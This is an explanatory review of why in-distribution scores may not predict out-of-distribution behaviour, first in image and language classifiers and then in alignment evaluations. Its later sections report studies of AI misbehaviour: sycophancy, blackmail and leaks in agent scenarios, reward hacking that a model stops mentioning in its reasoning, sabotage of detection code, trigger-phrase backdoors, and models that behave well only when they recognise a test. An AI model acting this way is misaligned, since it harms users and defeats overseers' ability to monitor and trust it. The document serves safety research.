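A network that fails on shifted data may not compute the core feature, or it may compute it but give it too little weight in the last layer. Suppose the last layer computes 1 × core + 2 × shortcut, where each feature is +1 or −1, and the network predicts the sign of the total. When the two features have opposite signs, the prediction matches the shortcut. Swapping the two weights would fix this network, but changing the last layer's weights can't fix a network that doesn't compute the core feature.

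Both kinds of network can have the same OOD accuracy, so researchers have to examine the features separately from the last layer to find out whether higher scores come with worse features.

### Equal scores, unequal generalisation

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and training examples, and differed only in the random starting weights of the new last layer and the order of the examples. On held-out MNLI examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

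The OOD test was HANS, which catches models that judge one sentence to imply another because the two share words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on swaps like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The spread was concentrated in one of HANS's six main categories, and results on the other five were reasonably consistent.

The MNLI scores could not have shown which copies were better. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the 9,815 examples. With that much agreement, chance alone can put two equally good copies up to about half a point apart, and the copies' scores spanned only 1.2 points.

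*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 copies. Some copies use the structure of the sentence, while others treat it more like an unordered bag of words. The two groups lie in separate basins, regions of low training error separated by higher error. The copies therefore seem to have learned different solutions, rather than the same solution to different degrees.

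*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares underspecification to a system with more unknowns than equations. The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions and gives no basis for choosing one, just as the ID score gives no basis for choosing among several equally accurate models.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the ID score conflicts with the desired behaviour. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect information that the rest of the image lacks, in which case the model with the best ID score has to use it. Networks trained in the same way should all share that defect. When the problem is underspecification, they instead behave differently from one another. D'Amour and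 colleagues found such differences in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

These experiments show that the score can be uninformative, but not that high scores are harmful. The BERT copy that got 66% of the swaps right had almost the same MNLI accuracy as the one that got none right. A developer who chose by MNLI score would have picked a copy more or less at random, which is risky but no worse than ignoring the score. D'Amour and colleagues also suggest that requiring the desired behaviour does not have to lower the in-distribution score.

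Small differences between seeds are often noise, even on in-distribution data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, of 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task, the 15% with the best validation scores were only 0.09% better than average on the test set. Selecting seeds for robustness can also fail. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often one can prove that no small change to an input will alter a network's answer. The correlation between networks' results on two test sets was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for the Mars Frost dataset.

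### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced a direct test of whether a network has learned the core feature.

1. Train a network in the usual way on data that contain a shortcut.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Collect a small labelled set in which the shortcut does not predict the label, for example with equal numbers of each bird on each background.
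4. Run these examples through the frozen network and record the features.
5. Fit a new last layer to the features by logistic regression.

If the new layer does well on the examples where the shortcut misleads, the frozen network must already have contained the core feature.

In Waterbirds, only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the "wrong" background. The table gives accuracy on the worst group (the combination of label and shortcut with the lowest accuracy) and average accuracy weighted by each group's share of the training data. The weighted average is in effect the ID score.

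| Dataset | Worst group, before and after retraining | ID accuracy, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |
| MultiNLI (the MNLI data) | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |

ID accuracy fell on all four datasets while worst-group accuracy rose, the same trade-off as in the shape-and-colour example. A developer choosing by ID score would therefore keep the original last layer each time and get lower worst-group accuracy. The features cannot explain this difference, because they are identical in the two networks.

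Kirichenko and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test pictures with plain grey. A network trained on pictures whose backgrounds always matched the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the ordinary test pictures and 94.0% on the grey ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the first network recognised birds almost as well.

But Waterbirds is weak evidence about what networks learn during training, because these networks had already trained on ImageNet. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds. That network reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds, so most of the bird features came from pretraining.

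Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on networks without pretraining gave mixed results. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half as the shortcut and a harder picture in its bottom half as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the core feature almost perfectly. When the digit always matched, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group, but a new last layer could still recover the core feature if the bottom half was another digit or an item of clothing. It recovered much less if the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck.

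In the last case, the feature is nearly missing. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses how this can happen in a simple two-layer network, which quickly learns the shortcut and barely changes its response to the core feature. Retraining the last layer cannot repair such a network.

### Higher scores and better core features

Izmailov and colleagues then asked whether models with higher ID accuracy have better or worse core features. They trained 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on satellite images and 40 on chest X-rays, varying architecture and pretraining. For each model, they compared ID accuracy with worst-group accuracy before and after retraining the last layer.

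Before retraining, ID accuracy was sometimes a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy. Many of the Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% whatever their ID accuracy. On CelebA, the model with the best worst-group accuracy (51%) had an ID accuracy of 95.45%, while another model reached 96.2%. After retraining, worst-group accuracy rose roughly linearly with ID accuracy on every dataset except the chest X-rays, and the models with the highest ID accuracy also did best on the worst group. Retraining rarely improved the chest X-ray models, possibly because their last layers already weighted the features well.

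This is the best direct evidence against the idea that high scores come from worse features. But the models differed in architecture and pretraining, so the experiment shows only that stronger networks tend to learn better core features, not that raising one network's ID score by some other method will improve its features.

The team also compared training methods while keeping the architecture fixed. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave 68.8% accuracy on the worst group, while group DRO, a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest error, gave 90.6%. After the last layer was retrained, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%. Across all the datasets, none of the specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining, so their advantage came mainly from better weights in the last layer.

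Longer training also had little effect on the features. Under some methods, worst-group accuracy fell late in training, but retraining the last layer recovered it. The later checkpoints relied more on the shortcut while still keeping the information about the core feature. Full fine-tuning, by contrast, can distort the features themselves, in which case retraining the last layer may not be enough.

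Retraining shows which features a network has learned, but not how the network will behave in use. It requires labelled examples in which the shortcut fails, and a developer who does not know about the shortcut may be unable to collect them.

### When better losses give less reusable features

In **transfer learning**, developers reuse a network's features for a task with different classes. Networks with higher accuracy on the original task usually do better on the new one too, although transfer learning also provides the strongest evidence for the pessimistic view. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained 16 architectures on ImageNet with the same settings and tested them on 12 other image datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy was 0.99 when they froze the features and fitted a new last layer, and 0.96 when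 they fine-tuned the whole network.

The first of these correlations disappeared in networks that other researchers had published. Those researchers had used different regularisation settings, which are meant to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. The settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their effect on the frozen features was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 architectures.

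Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) isolated this effect in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* by varying the loss, the quantity that training minimises, while keeping the architecture (ResNet-50) and the training images fixed. They trained eight networks with each of nine losses, then froze the features and fitted new last layers for other datasets.

| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Types of food | Car models | Pet breeds |
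|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (standard) | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 92.5% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

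The standard loss gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but, on most datasets, the most reusable features. Cosine softmax scored 0.9 points higher than the standard loss on ImageNet but 23.6 points lower on classifying car models.

The likely cause is **class separation**, which the researchers define as

1 − (average distance between images of the same class) / (average distance between all images),

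where they measure distance between the features of two images. The value is 0 if images of the same class are no closer together than other images, and 1 if all the images in a class have identical features. A network can classify sports cars on ImageNet more reliably if it gives them all nearly the same features. But a new last layer that has to tell one model of sports car from another needs the differences that the network has removed.

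Pet breeds fit this explanation because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, so the network was trained to tell most of them apart. Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

The researchers then varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss, keeping the architecture and data fixed. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% but lowered accuracy on car models from 62.9% to 45.1%. Raising it further to 0.08 lowered accuracy on car models to 25.7%, even though ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%.

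Two other results from Kornblith, Chen and colleagues make this finding less relevant to choosing a model. The choice of loss function mainly affected the last third of the network, which changes a lot during fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned whole networks on the new tasks, the best loss function was only 0.2 points ahead of the standard one on average, and the worst was about one point behind it.

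The other result is about OOD accuracy itself. When the classes stayed the same and only the images changed, the losses with higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better than the standard loss. On sketches of ImageNet objects, for example, cosine softmax scored 24.8% and the standard loss 21.8%. Features that discard differences within a class can therefore be worse for new classes but slightly better for the original classes when the images change.

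### Neural collapse and learning rates

**Neural collapse** is the extreme form of class separation. If training continues after the training error reaches zero, the features of each class can shrink towards a single point, with the points for different classes spread as far apart as possible.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two layers of the same trained network, an encoder and the projector that follows it. The projector's features had collapsed much further. A classifier using them had an error of 12.6% on the original 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 15.5% for the encoder's features. On eight other datasets, the average error was 66.4% with the projector's features and 41.9% with the encoder's.

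The same study included a version with a fixed output layer. Its encoder collapsed less, by the usual measure of variation within classes, yet it had higher error on both the original classes (16.4%) and the new datasets (57.4%). Less collapse therefore does not guarantee more reusable features. Collapse can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. In the version with the fixed output layer, the average detection error was 69.5% for the projector and 90.6% for the encoder.

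Research on learning rates also links class separation to better OOD accuracy. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data with known shortcuts and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The test data had the same classes, but the shortcuts no longer predicted the label. Higher learning rates generally led to higher OOD accuracy, greater use of core features and greater class separation.

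This need not contradict the results on transfer. A network that groups images by their true class, regardless of the shortcut, will have high class separation and do well when the shortcut fails, but it may have discarded details that a new task requires. Barsbey and colleagues also argue that large learning rates help on ordinary image tests partly because they reduce reliance on rare, hidden shortcuts. If so, the ID score and the use of core features can improve together.

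### Adversarial training

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's ordinary accuracy, but *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that adversarially trained networks matched or beat standard ones when transferred to 12 other datasets. With frozen features, the best adversarially trained network reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.3% for the best standard one. On classifying aircraft models, the figures were 44.2% and 38.5%. After full fine-tuning, the gap shrank to one percentage point on CIFAR-10 (98.7% against 97.7%) and almost nothing on aircraft.

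Part of the large CIFAR-10 gain may come from its small, 32-by-32-pixel images. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, and enlarged CIFAR images contain little of it. The best strength of adversarial training was about ten times lower for most of the other datasets. When Salman and colleagues shrank all the images to CIFAR size, the datasets behaved much more alike.

They also compared six architectures at a fixed strength of adversarial training. Here, higher ImageNet accuracy went with better transfer to CIFAR-10, and the correlation was stronger than for standard networks (R-squared of 0.97 against 0.79). The network with 66.1% ImageNet accuracy reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10, and the one with 41.0% reached 96.0%. But a standard network with 77.3% ImageNet accuracy reached only 97.5%, so ImageNet accuracy predicted transfer well only among networks with the same type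 of training.

The results on transfer differ mainly because the experiments varied different things.

| What varied | What stayed fixed | Transfer by networks with higher ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Data and training settings | Better |
| Loss | Data and architecture | Usually worse with frozen features, similar after full fine-tuning |
| Strength of adversarial training | Data and architecture | Often worse, especially with frozen features |
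| Architecture, all with strong adversarial training | Data and strength of adversarial training | Better |

A higher score is therefore a good sign when it comes from a better architecture, but it is much weaker evidence about the features when it comes from a change to the loss or regularisation, particularly if a developer plans to freeze the network and reuse it for other classes.

### Features with no relation to the label

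A network can also learn features that do not help its ID score. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied data with core features, which determine the label, and background features, which are unrelated to it, like the nuisance features described earlier. They proved that a two-layer network learns the background features even when there are no wrong labels to memorise.

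The cause is the ReLU, a common component that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise.

1. Because of its random starting weights, a neuron responds slightly more to one class than to the other.
2. Training strengthens this preference until the neuron is active for nearly all examples of its preferred class and almost none of the other.
3. An inactive neuron does not learn from an example, so its weights change only in response to its preferred class.
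4. Those examples contain both core and background features, and each update adds some of both to the neuron's weights.

In a linear network, every neuron learns from both classes. Examples of one class add the background to the weights and examples of the other subtract it, so the changes cancel. Suppose the background has an average strength of 0.5 and half the examples belong to each class. The average update along the background is then proportional to 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in the linear network, but to 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 in a ReLU neuron that ignores the second class.

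A neuron's weight on the background does no harm until the background changes. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0.8 on the background, and both features have a strength of 0.5. Its input is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If the background shifts to −0.7, the input becomes 0.5 − 0.56 = −0.06 and the neuron outputs zero. The network then loses the core feature's signal as well, although the core feature did not change.

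The theorem shows that ID error can approach zero while OOD error stays high, which explains a gap between the two scores. It does not show that OOD error rises as ID error falls. It also assumes a severe shift, in which background features that were always positive in training all become negative.

To look for the effect in larger networks, Zhang and colleagues trained student networks to reproduce the features of pretrained ones such as CLIP. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher but was trained only on the ID images. The students had similar ID accuracy to their teachers but much lower OOD accuracy. On the shifted versions of ImageNet, their effective robustness was only about halfway between that of standard networks and that of the pretrained ones.

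Zhang and colleagues attribute this to feature contamination and report supporting evidence, such as neurons that respond to only a few classes. Underspecification may also explain the result. A student that matches its teacher on ID images can still compute something different on images unlike any it has seen, even if its neurons have not learned background features. The experiment held the architecture and target features fixed and changed the training images, so it is better evidence for the value of varied training data than for any one explanation of why narrow data fail.

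## What benchmark scores say about a model's alignment

**Alignment** here means that a model behaves as its developers intend across situations, including untested ones. Developers cannot observe all of them, so they choose between checkpoints of a language model using three kinds of scores.

A **capability benchmark** measures how many tasks a model can do, such as mathematics problems. An **alignment test** measures how often a model behaves well when it could behave badly. Most such tests count refusals of harmful questions (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026), though some newer ones also give credit for a helpful explanation. A **reward model** is a second network that scores answers, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

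| Score | In-distribution (ID) data | Out-of-distribution (OOD) data |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | New tasks like those in training | Other subjects, other formats, longer tasks |
| Alignment test | New prompts like those in safety training, such as harmful requests in a chat | Work as an agent with tools, long conversations, unfamiliar temptations |
| Reward model | Answers like those that people compared | Answers that a model writes after training to raise its reward |

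These boundaries are rough, because developers rarely publish everything a model trained on.

The plots of image classifiers had accuracy on both axes. A plot of capability against misbehaviour compares two different quantities, so the evidence for accuracy on the line would not apply to it even if the data stayed the same. Reward models add another difficulty because training against the reward causes the distribution shift. Each update changes the answers that the reward model scores.

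### Would the rising line carry over?

The reasons for expecting a rising line come mostly from image classification, so applying them to alignment is an inference. Four differences weaken it.

**A model's capability may transfer to a new situation while the goal it serves does not.** For example, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. During training the user was always right, and the model always confirmed the answer. In the test the user was wrong, for instance proposing 8 for 48 and 18, when the answer is 6. A model that checks the arithmetic and a model that always agrees would both get a perfect score on new examples like those in training, but only the model that checks would be right in the test.

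Greater skill does not correct a wrong goal. Suppose two models have learned the same slightly wrong goal, which conflicts with the intended one in a fifth of new situations. One model achieves what it aims at 70% of the time and the other 95%. The weaker model does the intended thing in 56% of new situations and something unwanted in 14%. The stronger model does the intended thing in 76% and something unwanted in 19%. The stronger model would score higher on an out-of-distribution test that counts completed tasks, even though it also does harm more often.

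**A model can behave differently when it recognises a test.** The theory behind the rising line assumes that the shift doesn't depend on the model, but the effect of moving from testing to real use depends on how well a language model can tell the two apart. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of tempting situations, whether or not they are tests. Model B would misbehave in 15%, but it recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. B fails only 3% of the tests, so a developer would choose it over A, even though B misbehaves more often in real use.

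**Scores may be saturated.** If a model passes all 500 prompts in a test, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or about 6,000 failures in a million similar conversations. Two checkpoints with perfect scores can therefore differ a lot in practice, just as models with similar in-distribution accuracy on Camelyon17 can differ a lot in out-of-distribution accuracy.

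**Few models are independent of one another.** Miller and colleagues fitted a line to more than a thousand classifiers, but studies of alignment usually have a few dozen models, many of them from the same developers. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), two safety benchmarks had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, suggesting a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

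### Do more capable models behave better?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), the largest early comparison of capability and safety scores, Ren, Basart and colleagues found positive, negative and near-zero correlations, depending on the safety benchmark. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on twelve benchmarks, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. A positive correlation means that more capable models tend to get better safety scores.

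| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by a language model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | People's votes between two anonymous answers | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
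| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA are therefore about as closely related to capability as one capability benchmark is to another, and a developer could raise both scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety.

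They tentatively separate tests of moral knowledge, which more capable models pass more often, from tests of **propensity**, or what a model tends to do. This distinction would explain why a model can score well on ETHICS and still flatter its users, but they warn against relying on it without measuring. The table has only two propensity tests, which are too few to establish a rule. MACHIAVELLI's negative correlation also reflects small differences in behaviour, because scores varied little between models.

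Newer results for agents are weaker and less consistent. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and compared it with three kinds of behaviour: succeeding at customer-service tasks for a shop, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios where the model had a motive for them, and refusing harmful requests disguised by a **jailbreak**, a prompt designed to get around safety training.

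| Behaviour | Correlation with capability, original models | Correlation with capability, after adding newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

Among the original models, the contrast between completing tasks and avoiding blackmail held when any one model or developer was removed. Someone who chose from that group by capability would have got a model that was better at completing tasks but also more likely to blackmail. Among the 19 added models with results for blackmail and leaks, however, the correlation with capability was +0.07. The confidence interval for all 40 models still includes −0.44, so it is unclear whether the relation has weakened.

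A model's developer seems to matter more than its capability. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaks in 85% of decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and over half in resisting jailbreaks. Within a single developer's models, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero. There were only a few models from each developer, so these shares are imprecise, but they fit the idea that safety depends on training choices that a capability score does not reflect.

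*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models use harmful tools when working as agents, also found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's safety and its Chatbot Arena rating.

None of these studies follows one model through training, but the mathematics fine-tuning runs described earlier do. In those runs, reasoning improved across subjects while the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

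### Alignment tests that disagree with one another

Choosing a model by its score on an alignment test avoids the problem of using capability as a substitute for alignment, but only if the test measures something that generalises beyond its own prompts. If it does, models that do well on one test of refusal or bias should do well on others.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, analysed scores from 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the median model scored almost as well as the best, and four more because the answer format distorted the scores. Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks mostly ranked the models alike, whatever ability they were meant to measure, but safety benchmarks often did not. Two tests for refusal, for bias or for detecting unsafe content frequently had a correlation near or below zero, even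 though both were supposed to measure the same thing. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

How a test is scored explains part of this. Tests that use a language model to judge free-form answers tended to rank models similarly. Whether two tests shared this scoring method predicted their correlation far better than whether they shared a subject. A multiple-choice refusal test gave rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of other refusal tests.

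Some tests also measure something other than what they are meant to. BBQ, for example, is meant to detect bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, the order was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report for a new model.

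Desai and colleagues point out that weak correlations do not prove that the tests are bad. "Bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies, with a separate test measuring each one well. Either way, anyone choosing a checkpoint learns little from a high score on one test about behaviour that another test covers.

The alignment tests showed one strong negative relation. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, so the model with the best refusal score may be among the least useful. This is the closest result in the study to an inverse line, and it occurs because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests.

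Wang and colleagues found a similar loophole in R-Judge, where models read records of an agent's actions and decide whether they were unsafe. The benchmark's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records found). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

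F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

A model can also score well on a safety benchmark because it is incompetent. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets a good score. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, which had the second-lowest GPQA score. Lack of skill cannot be the whole explanation, since the model with the lowest GPQA score was among the less safe. But a developer who compares early and late checkpoints on such a test could mistake growing skill for worsening alignment.

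### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update's offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

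The reward seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This case differs from the failures of image classifiers because the trial used real ChatGPT users, so its conversations came from nearly the same source as those after the release. The measure failed because people often like answers that agree with them. Testing on more varied data would not have helped without also scoring the answers for sycophancy. The case shows that favourable scores can accompany bad behaviour, but since it covers a single release rather than many checkpoints, it does not show that candidates with better scores generally behaved worse.

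### What happens when developers select for reward

Africa and Mani prove when selecting for a high score makes behaviour worse. A model writes k answers to a prompt, and a procedure keeps the highest-scoring one. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and the risk never falls as k grows. Selection never raises the risk if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be misaligned.

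Suppose that half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 30% of the high-scoring answers and 10% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned. A random answer is misaligned 20% of the time. The higher-scoring of two random answers has a high score 75% of the time, so it is misaligned 25% of the time. The highest-scoring of four is misaligned 28.75% of the time.

The relation can also reverse near the top of the scale. In another invented example, the reward is a good guide for most answers, but a rare kind of flattering answer gets the highest score.

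| Score | Share of answers | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% |
| High | 49% | 5% |
| Highest | 1% | 80% |

| Answers to choose from | Risk that the chosen answer is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% |
| 4 | 9.5% |
| 16 | 16.1% |
| 100 | 52.5% |

Mild selection halves the risk, but strong selection almost triples it. Although Africa and Mani analyse only the choice among answers, the same reasoning applies to choosing among checkpoints.

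Researchers call the harmful part of this process **reward overoptimisation**. The standard experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgements are expensive, the team used one large reward model, the gold model, as the ground truth. They trained smaller proxy models to imitate it, then optimised a language model against a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

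They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gain in the gold score roughly followed

d(α − βd) when choosing the best of several answers, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted numbers. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from choosing the best answer peaks at d = 2.5 and is back to zero at d = 5. Larger proxies trained on more data delayed the decline.

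Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that cautiously combining several reward models removed most of the decline. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes within the first pass through the data. Reward is therefore a useful guide early in training but becomes dangerous to rely on later, and researchers can't tell from the reward alone when this change occurs.

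A small training run at Google, not part of any production model, shows the same kind of failure in a signal that developers use to monitor a model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes what happened when the run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked for signs of **reward hacking**, or earning reward without doing the task as intended.

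Over the training run, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. A developer who picked the checkpoint that mentioned hacking least would probably have picked one that hacked more.

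In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. This comparison does not show that the pressure also caused the extra hacking, since hacking often increases during reinforcement learning anyway.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

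The studies above mostly compare finished models or answers. Fine-tuning experiments can show directly whether behaviour in one domain carries over to others.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained insecure code and did not mention the security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The same answers did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. Because the code was identical in both datasets, a test of the code alone could not have shown which model had become hostile. Another version of the model misbehaved only when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, so a test without the phrase would not have revealed the problem.

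To tell whether alignment in the training domain predicts alignment elsewhere, we would need to plot one against the other over many checkpoints. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The team fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on bad advice about narrow topics, such as risky investments. They compared each model's loss on this kind of advice with the harmlessness of its answers to general questions, as judged by language models. In most cases, broad misalignment grew as the loss fell.

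The models with the lowest fine-tuning loss behaved worst outside the training domain, so a better in-distribution score predicted worse behaviour elsewhere. But a low loss here means that a model has learned to give bad financial advice. A developer who scored the advice for soundness would have seen behaviour get worse both inside and outside the training domain. Alignment in the training domain therefore seems to be positively correlated with alignment elsewhere, which supports the hope that good behaviour in one domain also spreads. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues measured loss rather than alignment on the training domain.

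They also looked for runs that had learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They trained one model on the financial data with several learning-rate schedules. The apparent differences in alignment between runs with similar losses shrank as they asked more questions. The 100 copies of BERT, by contrast, had similar scores but differed greatly in how they generalised. However, they tested only one model on one dataset, and the schedules may have varied too little to produce a different solution.

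Fine-tuning on harmless data may not be safe either. The team built one dataset from the most upvoted chemistry answers on Stack Overflow and another from the most downvoted. Both caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Averages could also hide part of the damage, because harmlessness scores after fine-tuning ranged from 73 to 99 across questions.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) comes closest to a realistic choice between checkpoints. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged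 the work 12% of the time.

The team then applied ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it worked with tools. Only the chat tests were in-distribution for the safety training, so the ID score improved without a matching improvement in OOD behaviour. A developer with only chat tests could not have told this checkpoint from a well-behaved one. The researchers had deliberately taught the model how to cheat, so the experiment shows that this gap can occur but doesn't measure how often it does.

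### Tests that a model can recognise

Safety training can fail to transfer because the new situation looks different from training. A harder problem arises when a model infers that it is being tested, because more tests may not reveal the misbehaviour.

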